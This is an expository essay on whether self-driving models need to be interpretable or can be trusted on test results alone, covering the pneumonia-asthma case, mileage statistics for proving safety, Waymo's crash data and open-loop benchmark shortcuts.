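Bereaved families may also want to know why a car hit someone, whether or not the answer prevents another death. That is a reason to value explanations, but a weak reason to keep a safer car off the road, because human drivers would go on killing more people than the car would, leaving more families bereaved.

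*Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, cites a study in which citizen juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings. Driving is probably closer to health care in this respect than to a court's decision on bail, because a passenger mainly wants to arrive unhurt and nobody is judging her.

### The debate in Long Beach

The two sides met in December 2017 at a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, in Long Beach, California. The symposium was called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which is also the title of the later paper from Rudin's group. The symposium's organisers had already written in their abstract that black-box models "will not suffice" for safe self-driving, because people need ways to understand the models' rare but serious mistakes.

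The 2017 conference panel listed as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* argued over whether interpretability is necessary in machine learning. Caruana and Simard, both of Microsoft Research, said it is. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University disagreed.

LeCun argued that testing is what counts in the end, and used medicine as his example. Drug developers test in stages, starting with animals, and they stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug works so well that withholding it would be wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana answered, citing his own work on pneumonia, that a test can have a fault that nobody notices until they can read the model. LeCun conceded only that people have to be careful in testing.

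LeCun had a related dispute at the same conference with Ali Rahimi, who had compared current machine learning to alchemy because so many of its methods lacked a theory. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of how they worked. Steam engines ran for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. But the precedent gives limited reassurance about vehicles, because steam boilers exploded and killed people for much of that time.

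### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, Caruana and his colleagues trained several kinds of model on pneumonia patients' records to predict each patient's probability of dying (Caruana, 2017, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*). The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network.

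Another model was less accurate but learned rules that people could read. One of the rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the team asked them about the rule, they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and get to care sooner, and once they arrive, doctors treat them aggressively, perhaps in intensive care. The early, aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

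The team was fairly sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. If the hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. The team decided not to use it.

Some invented figures show why the test gave no warning. Say that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive treatment, 11% of other patients die, and 25% of those with asthma would die if doctors sent them home. The network predicts 5% for a patient with asthma. The test records come from patients who had the same intensive treatment, so they confirm the prediction. The test measured

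P(death | asthma, treated intensively)

and the hospital needed to know

P(death | asthma, sent home).

No amount of extra test data of the same kind would have revealed the difference.

Years later Caruana returned to the data with a generalised additive model, which gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results, so a doctor can see each factor's effect separately. It was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. It had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk of death, presumably for the same reason as asthma. Neither pattern had shown up in the rule-based model. If the team had corrected the neural network only for asthma and then used it, it might have recommended sending heart patients home.

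Caruana does not think the pattern itself is an error. An insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing treatment should use it. He thinks deleting asthma from the data wouldn't help, and that it is better to keep it in a readable model and edit what the model has learned about it. He is less optimistic than Rudin about how accurate readable models can be. In the abstract of a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he wrote that the most accurate models usually aren't very intelligible.

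LeCun's side can fairly answer that the team ran the wrong test. Nobody had measured what happens to patients when the model is used to decide who goes home. A trial that used the model to decide for half the patients and left the rest to doctors would have exposed the problem, although some patients with asthma might have died before anyone stopped it. Reading the rule exposed it without putting patients at risk. The case therefore doesn't refute the premise that a sound test measures harm. But the team, who were experts, couldn't tell from their accurate score that the test was unsuitable.

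A driving model could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a sharp bend has few recorded crashes because drivers slow down for it. A network trained to predict crashes by location would rate the bend as safe, and a planner that drives faster where the predicted risk is low would take it too fast. A network that imitates human drivers would also slow down and so avoid this error. Car testers also have an advantage over doctors because they can run closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what it meets next, in a simulator where a car that leaves the road injures nobody. But they still have to think of testing the bend, and driving models have passed misleading tests of other kinds.

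### Medicines with no known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London developed the comparison with medicine in a 2019 article for the Hastings Center Report, a journal of medical ethics. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors may use these drugs because trials and experience show that they work, and London sees no reason to hold a diagnostic program to a stricter standard. According to *Data over dialogue*, he concludes that medical AI should prioritize accuracy when it conflicts with interpretability, because less accurate systems harm patients.

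London also distrusts explanations because medicine has often had wrong ones. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The explanation made sense and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so doctors had reason to keep prescribing them until a large American trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

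Knowing how a drug works helps an application to the US Food and Drug Administration, but a company can win approval without it. The law requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug is effective, and the labels of some approved drugs list the mechanism as unknown. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) tries to use the drug comparison to argue the opposite, but it overstates the rule when it says that the agency usually requires a biological mechanism as well as clinical results.

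*Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* gives a different reason why knowing a mechanism is useful. A trial establishes that a drug works for a specific condition in a carefully defined group of patients. Knowing the mechanism lets doctors guess better which other patients the drug will help, so they need fewer trials and meet fewer surprises. For a car, another city, or the same city in snow, is the equivalent of another group of patients.

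A bigger weakness in the comparison with drugs is that driving software changes with each update, whereas a drug's manufacturer has to keep selling the same molecule that was tested. Retraining can alter a network's behaviour in any situation, so a year of results for one version may not hold for the next.

The argument for testing therefore still holds for any version that the company freezes. An authority could approve version 14 on its record and require a new test for version 15, as it would for a new drug. In practice, though, measuring rare injuries directly takes a great many miles, and a company that updates its cars every few weeks can't drive that many miles again each time. It could use a shorter test for small updates, but then somebody has to decide which updates are small, and after retraining even the maker may not know.

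### When the road changes and the software doesn't

David Bau made a more general case against relying on tests in a blog post, *In Code We Trust?* (2017). He acknowledges that deep networks go through more testing than any person hired for the same job, and that his physician friends regard a rigorous trial as the ultimate proof. But he objects that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. An input of just 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a frame from a car's camera contains millions of bits.

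The arithmetic is right, but testers don't need to try a fixed share of all possible pictures, just as pollsters don't need to interview a fixed share of the population. If testers draw situations at random from the roads where the car will drive, the precision of the estimated injury rate depends on how many situations they draw and how often injuries happen, not on the number of possible pictures.

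Bau's other objection is better. A sample describes the world it came from, and the world changes. For a car this can be written as

harm per mile = Σ (share of miles in situation s) × (harm per mile in situation s)

where the sum runs over every kind of situation. Imagine a robotaxi that injures one person per 10 million miles by day and ten per 10 million miles by night. If a tenth of the test miles are at night, the test gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 injuries per 10 million miles. The company then extends its hours until 40% of its miles are at night. The rate rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, though nobody has touched the software.

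A careful tester would record day and night separately and correct for the new hours. That works for every difference the tester thought to record, but not for others, such as a new style of electric scooter or a change in how delivery drivers park. Bau accepts that tests are enough where the world never changes and has few possible states. In other settings, he wants code to follow rules that people can understand, so they can anticipate what it will do in situations nobody has tested.

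Someone on Hinton's side could reply that authorities should keep measuring after approval and withdraw a car whose record gets worse. This sensible policy would catch the night-driving problem in the example, but only after the car had injured people.

### People are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues asked in a 2019 article in Philosophy & Technology whether critics of opaque software apply a double standard, since human judgement is also opaque. When people ask a judge or a driver for an explanation, they expect everyday reasons, such as "I thought the light was green", not a description of the person's neurons. Zerilli and his colleagues think it is unfair to demand a deeper account from a machine, and they warn that this demand could prevent useful systems from being used.

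Hinton illustrated the point for the University of Toronto's news pages by drawing a 2 and asking what made it a two. Whatever feature people name, he said, he can draw a 2 that lacks it. He thinks radiologists read scans in the same way.

Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, adds in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?* that people can wrongly explain their own decisions. He cites a study of Israeli parole judges, who refused more applications the longer they had gone without a food break. Any of the judges could have given a respectable legal reason for each refusal. Other researchers have disputed the finding, partly because the cases did not come up in random order. Lee predicts that if a law forced companies to explain their systems' decisions, they would train one network to write explanations and another to tell these from human ones, and set the two against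 each other until the explanations were thoroughly convincing. People would then find it harder to overturn a bad decision. Rudin also distrusts such explanations but wants readable models instead, while Hinton concludes that regulators should stop asking for explanations.

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, finds the comparison with people too hasty. A human brain isn't transparent, but people can explain their actions using what they know about how the world works, and almost everyone who denies this still asks other people for reasons. A driver who says "a ball rolled out, so I expected a child" has told the listener something that also applies the next time a ball rolls out. She may be wrong about what made her brake, but she knows that children follow balls, and an examiner can ask her about it.

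Licensing human drivers depends on this sort of shared knowledge. A British learner drives for about forty minutes in front of an examiner, and serious crashes are too rare for anyone to estimate a learner's crash rate in that time. The test works because the examiner knows what people are like. A learner who stops for a woman in a red coat will stop for one in a green coat, and she won't mistake a low yellow moon for a traffic light. She also wants to stay alive. Police and insurers have decades of records on how people drive after passing. The examiner only has to check that this learner can do what other safe drivers can do.

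A new network has no such background. It may stop for the red coat and not the green one because of something in its training pictures, and an examiner would learn very little from forty faultless minutes. Passengers can't learn much from their rides either. *Trust in AI* (2022) states in its subtitle that interaction with a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that may well describe how people come to trust a robotaxi. Twenty smooth rides will reassure most passengers, but a car that caused ten times as many deaths as a human driver would almost always give them twenty smooth rides too.

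This reply rules out only a short test for a network. If a network has driven enough miles for its injury rate to be clear, the examiner's background knowledge matters much less, and Zerilli's complaint becomes hard to dismiss. It would be odd to demand an explanation from a network whose driving record is longer and better than any human's.

Even then, a person's blind spot affects one car, while a network's blind spot is in every car that runs the same version. A fleet driven by people and a fleet driven by one network can therefore carry different risks with the same average injury rate. If a city introduces a road sign that the network misreads, every car in the fleet will get it wrong on the same morning. But the fleet also builds up a record faster than any person could, and the maker can send a correction to every car.

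### Trusting a process for its record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), writing in the journal Minds and Machines, offer a theory of why a good track record might be enough. They discuss computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for a scientist to check. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time, even if she doesn't follow the steps. People trust thermometers in the same way, though most couldn't explain how a digital one works.

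Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a program is reliable: checks that it does the mathematics correctly and that its results match the world, checks that the results hold up when conditions vary, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. All four are available for a weather simulation, because physicists wrote the equations and can compare the code with them. An end-to-end driving model has no equations for yielding to pedestrians, so its makers can't check its code for that behavior in the same way. They must rely much more heavily on varying the conditions and on the model's history.

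"Most of the time" is also far too low a standard for a car. A network could decide correctly in 99.99% of its encounters with pedestrians and still be dangerous, because a robotaxi fleet may have thousands of such encounters a day.

To use a driving record as evidence, someone has to decide which process the record belongs to. This is a long-standing philosophical problem for reliabilism, and it has practical consequences here. Suppose a network has driven ten million miles without a serious injury, nearly all of them in dry weather in Arizona, and the company has updated it five times along the way. The record might belong to the company's software in general, to the current version, or to the current version on dry roads. Each description gives a different number of miles and could lead to a different verdict. People don't worry about this with a thermometer because they know roughly what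 could make it stop working, and they use that understanding to decide how far its record extends.

### What an explanation adds after a trusted test

In "Against Interpretability" (Philosophy & Technology, 2020), Maya Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justified confidence in the output or protection against discrimination. They can often get these things more directly. For example, someone worried about discrimination can examine the training data and compare results across groups. On this view, a regulator should first say what an explanation is for, then ask whether a test would serve that purpose better.

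For cars, it makes sense to test directly for the problem people are worried about. If the worry is that a car brakes late for wheelchair users, a thousand closed-loop tests with wheelchairs will settle the question sooner than studying the network's weights. Lipton, who does not oppose interpretability research, also complains that researchers rarely ask why people want explanations.

But a test includes wheelchairs only if somebody thinks of them. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim link the need for interpretability to this kind of gap in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which includes autonomous cars among its opening examples. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) summarises their view as being that the need arises when people can't state the problem completely and so can't optimise or validate a solution directly. Driving fits that description.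 If Elluswamy is right that nobody can write down all the small value judgements in driving, a complete marking scheme for them is impossible too.

Krishnan's and Hinton's arguments work best for a decision about one version of a model on roads like those in the test. If the authority trusts the measurement there, an explanation wouldn't change its decision. Caruana's team thought they had a measurement they could trust, but learned from a readable rule that they didn't. A company that wants to take its robotaxis from Phoenix to Minneapolis has no record of how they drive in snow. It can test again in Minneapolis, starting with a human behind the wheel, or it can give the authority a reason to expect the same behaviour on a snow-covered road with no visible lane markings. If the model is opaque, that reason would probably have to come from more tests.

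## How many miles of driving would a test need?

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people that year, a rate of only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show whether they were safer.

### Miles without a death

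Suppose harmful events happen independently of each other, at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without an event is 1 − r. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. The tester wants a car with rate r to have little chance of passing by luck. For confidence C, that chance should be 1 − C:

e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

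For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the number of failure-free miles the tester needs is 3 divided by the rate. That is 275 million miles without a death at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

The 95% is the chance that the test will fail a car exactly as deadly as human drivers, though it is easy to misread as the chance that a car that passes is safe. Suppose companies submit 100 designs, of which 95 are exactly as deadly as human drivers and five never kill anyone. About five of the 95 will drive 275 million miles without a death by luck, so roughly half the designs that pass will be no better than people. The chance that a passing design is safer than human drivers therefore depends partly on how good the designs were likely to be before the test.

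The formula also assumes that events are independent. If a faulty map update causes four crashes on one morning, the miles contain less information than the formula assumes.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to its June 2026 safety update. At that rate, it could cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it drives those miles with passengers on board, so it collects the evidence after someone has decided to release the cars.

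### One death during the test

If a death occurs, the tester has to allow for the chance that a car with rate r would have caused one death or none. For k deaths the condition becomes

e^(−rn) × (1 + rn + (rn)²/2 + … + (rn)ᵏ/k!) = 1 − C

If one death occurs during the test, rn has to reach 4.74 instead of 3, which raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A second death raises it to about 578 million. A car with one death in 435 million miles has a death rate less than a quarter of the human rate, but this is only just enough evidence that it is no worse than human drivers.

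The tester also has to set the rules in advance. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs and the company asks to continue to 435 million. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5% to about 7.6%. If the company can ask for another extension after each death, that chance keeps rising.

A test that allows no deaths also fails many good cars. A car five times safer than human drivers would cause 0.6 deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it has a 45% chance of causing at least one and failing. An authority that wants to approve such cars reliably needs a longer test that allows some deaths.

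### Showing that a car is better than people

A company will usually want to claim that its car is better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate the miles for this as

n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (r₀ − r₁))²

where r₀ is the human rate and r₁ is the car's true rate. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance, called the power of the test, that a car which really is that much better will pass. If the car is 20% better, r₁ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 11 billion miles. About 99 people would die during the test, compared with 124 if human drivers had covered the same distance.

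| What the tester wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, from a clean run | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than people, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

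If the tester accepts a 50% chance of failing a car that is 20% better, the mileage needed to compare death rates falls to about 5 billion miles. If the car is only 5% better, it rises to 215 billion. Even at 4 million miles a week, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

These figures are somewhat low because Kalra and Paddock treat the human fatality rate as a known constant. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A car that is safer than human drivers when its test begins may no longer be safer when the test ends.

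### Hazards that an average hides

A car can have a low injury rate and still fail every time it meets a particular rare hazard. Suppose a fallen power cable lies across the lane once in every 10 million miles, on average, and the car always drives into it. A 20-million-mile test would meet this hazard twice on average, but has an e⁻² chance, or about 14%, of never meeting it. The car could therefore pass with an excellent record, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would then meet the hazard about twenty times in its first year.

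A longer test of 30 million miles would have a 95% chance of encountering this hazard at least once. Longer tests help less when there are many rarer hazards. If 50 situations each arose once in a billion miles, together they would cause five serious crashes per 100 million miles, but a 20-million-mile test would encounter only one of them on average. Fixing that one completely would remove only a fiftieth of the danger.

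Real software has faults like this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Some mistakes also do not show up in injury counts because nobody happens to get hurt. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin while the company's injury figures remained very good.

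### The same problem in aircraft

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of testing for rare failures long before anyone sold a self-driving car. They commonly require that a critical computer have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long a tester would wait to see one failure at that rate. It would take about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, with one computer, and 114 years with 10,000 computers running at once.

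Cars have an easier target than the aircraft computer. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, some 2,700 times the failure rate allowed for that computer. A large robotaxi fleet can therefore test claims about deaths that no aircraft maker could test for its software. This advantage shrinks as people demand safer cars. Butler and Finelli used the term "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below one in 10 million hours, and a car would reach that level for deaths if it were about three times safer than human drivers.

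Tracking how fast software improves does not necessarily avoid the wait. In this method, developers fix a fault, run the program until the next one appears, and fit a curve to the lengthening gaps. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. They projected that the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

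Testing finds frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Self-driving companies' records of disengagements, when a human test driver takes over, show a similar curve. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. Forecasts from such models can help a company plan its testing, but in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue against basing safety decisions on them. Engineers could halve the number of disengagements by fixing clumsy lane changes without fixing any of the deadly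 faults.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for what a clean record can support. If an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Likewise, a car that has driven 20 million miles without a serious crash has a 10% chance of driving another 180 million without one. Anyone claiming much better odds needs some reason besides its mileage to believe that the car is safe.

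### Counting what engineers already knew

Bayesian statistics can include that other reason. An assessor writes down how likely each possible death rate seemed before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. But nobody can honestly write down a probability for every possible rate. If the assessor fills the gaps with a convenient curve and the test then produces no deaths, the conclusion may come mostly from the curve.

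Zhao, Salako and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a few beliefs that she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than people. Many probability curves fit that statement, and the method uses the one that is least favourable to the car. With no deaths in the test, the least favourable curve puts the remaining 10% on a car only just worse than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to expose. The assessor's confidence after n clean miles is then at least

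θ e^(−εn) ÷ (θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn))

where θ is her earlier confidence, ε is the rate the engineers were aiming for, and p is the human rate.

If θ is 90% and ε is a hundredth of the human rate, a car needs 69 million clean miles to give 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. If θ is 10%, it needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million corresponds to a θ of almost exactly 50%, which means the assessor thinks the car is as likely as not to have met its target.

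Well-founded confidence before the test can therefore reduce the driving needed by about 400 million miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the 90% might come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. An opaque model makes such confidence harder to justify, because an assessor cannot trace requirements through an end-to-end network. A company that wants the assessor to count more than the mileage has to find the evidence in earlier tests, in verified equipment around the network, or in methods for examining the network itself.

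Strong confidence also increases the effect of a death on the required mileage. With θ at 90% and one death, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 69 million for a clean record. Under what is now the least favourable curve, a car that met its target would be practically perfect and would hardly ever have killed anyone. The death is therefore strong evidence that the car is slightly too dangerous. An assessor can soften this severe result only by justifying a more detailed belief about how safe the car was.

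An assessor using the method still has to justify the 90%, and a company that built the car is likely to overestimate it. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind the method complained that people still claim great safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

### When an update arrives

All these calculations assume that the same car drives every mile, but companies keep retraining their networks. The earlier miles still provide some evidence of the new version's safety if there is good reason to think it is at least as safe as the old one, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how much.

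In one example, a version of the driving system has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence given the strong prior belief. The company then replaces it with a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

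That last figure is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design before it drove, whereas she trusts the new one only through its comparison with the old one. At 80%, that comparison is weak. A longer record for the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. If the old version drives for billions of miles without a death, it begins to look exceptionally good, and the assessor has more reason to suspect that the new version is worse.

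A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week needs about five weeks for 19 million miles and about ten months for 170 million. The length of the test therefore depends heavily on whether a company can justify 99% confidence or only 80%. A company might reasonably claim 99% for a small, reviewed edit to hand-written code, but after retraining a model it has to support its confidence with tests of the new version.

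Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of how software improves assume every fix works, although a bad fix can add a fault more dangerous than the one it removed. They think the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the new software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. The calculation that Zhao, Salako and colleagues use for an update also applies when a car moves to another city, with the new roads in place of the new software.

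### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce rare situations on demand. A car meets the fallen cable once in 10 million miles, but engineers could simulate it 1,000 times, with different light, traffic and cable positions. If the car stops every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of such encounters. On the road, this hazard would then cause fewer than 0.03 crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 10 billion real miles to meet the cable 1,000 times.

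In this calculation, the simulator provides the chance that the car fails when it meets the hazard, but how often it meets one has to be measured on real roads. If cables fall ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the danger is ten times larger, however many simulations they ran. And if the simulated cable is easier to see than a real one, the 1,000 runs don't measure how often the car would fail in real encounters.

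By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on public roads. The two totals shouldn't be added, because the value of a simulated mile as evidence depends on how accurate the simulator is. Zhao, Salako and colleagues count simulation as a reason for confidence before road testing begins. A good simulation record can raise an assessor's θ, which reduces the miles the car has to drive. The same applies to simulated tests of an updated version.

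Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars avoid the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have. It cannot reveal mistakes that only a neural network would make, because records of human crashes don't include them.

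### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company publishes how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
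| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Waymo takes its human crash rates from police reports in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These choices greatly affect the rates. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 0.10 in Phoenix, so a single national average would misstate the human rate in both cities.

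The comparison also has to use the same unit for both. If two human-driven cars each go 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. Waymo counts its own crashes per vehicle, so it counts human crashes the same way. Dividing human crashes by total miles would have made people look nearly twice as safe.

The federal road safety agency estimates that people fail to report 32% of crashes with any injury to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figures for these crashes upwards. It makes no adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deploys or someone is seriously injured. Since Waymo has to report even minor crashes, leaving out the adjustment probably favours the human drivers.

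Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In Waymo's later update, at 170 million miles, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92%. Waymo has not published the newest totals in a journal, but it calculated them with the same methods and releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

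The evidence on injuries is now strong. With three serious crashes, the formula for k events gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 7.8 crashes over this distance, compared with 58 for human drivers. Only an enormous error in the benchmark could reverse that. The result for all injuries rests on many more crashes, though the advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

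The percentages compare robotaxis with a human average that includes drunk drivers and old cars, so they don't show that robotaxis are safer than a sober person in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared the robotaxis with recent car models over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims, which suggests that newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow. Robotaxis also drive some miles empty, which could reduce injuries but cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

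Results for a single city are much less certain. Waymo's June update reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A driver of ordinary human ability would also have had none about 30% of the time.

Waymo's safety record covers many software releases and includes the help that remote staff give cars in unclear situations, so it can't show how safe the network would be without that help. Waymo pools the releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. For serious injuries, though, its fleet is now big enough to test a single release. At the benchmark rate of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, a release would need about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, and Waymo drives that far in under four weeks. These results apply only to Waymo, and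 Tesla's safety figures are in dispute.

The evidence on deaths is still insufficient. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish a separate count of deaths. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's serious category includes deaths and contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal. If all three were, the test would need about 711 million miles. The national death rate is also only a rough guide to city streets, where cars travel more slowly.

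The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes were counted as fatal, its death rate would be near the human average. That count is unlikely to be right, because most serious crashes are not fatal. Measuring the death rate of one software release directly would take about 16 months at Waymo's present pace of driving, even if nobody died, and Waymo would almost certainly have replaced the software by then.

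## How can a driving model pass a test for the wrong reasons?

Sixteen months is too long to spend measuring each release, so developers judge new models by shorter tests on recorded drives and in simulators. These tests are useful only if a model has to drive well to pass. Some models pass by using a shortcut, a pattern in the data that predicts the right answer in training and testing but isn't what makes the answer right.

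### A driver with no camera

Researchers have often compared end-to-end driving models on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. In these open-loop tests, the model receives one moment from a recording and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, but its prediction has no effect on what happens next. The main score is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. A second score is how often the predicted path overlaps another road user.

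In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a network that used no camera or lidar. Its only input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four recent frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Judging by its layers, it had about 283,000 parameters, slightly more than Nvidia's 2016 steering network. Its path had an average error of 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based system in the comparison, and 1.03 for UniAD, another well-known one. The network's path hit something slightly more often than VAD's, in 0.19% of cases compared with 0.14%, but that difference came from only two or three of the 4,819 samples.

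The comparison with the blind network was unfair to UniAD, because UniAD's planner did not receive the car's speed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran a fairer comparison in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They removed the car's past positions from the blind network's inputs, because a human driver had produced them, and tested the camera systems with and without data on the car's own motion. They also added a third score, for planned paths that cross the edge of the road.

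| What the planner received | Average error | Hits a road user | Crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion only (blind network) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, same model with blank pictures | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
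| No model: keep going straight at the present speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank pictures, it could no longer detect any objects, yet its planned path barely got worse. When they kept the original pictures but gave the model half the car's real speed, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

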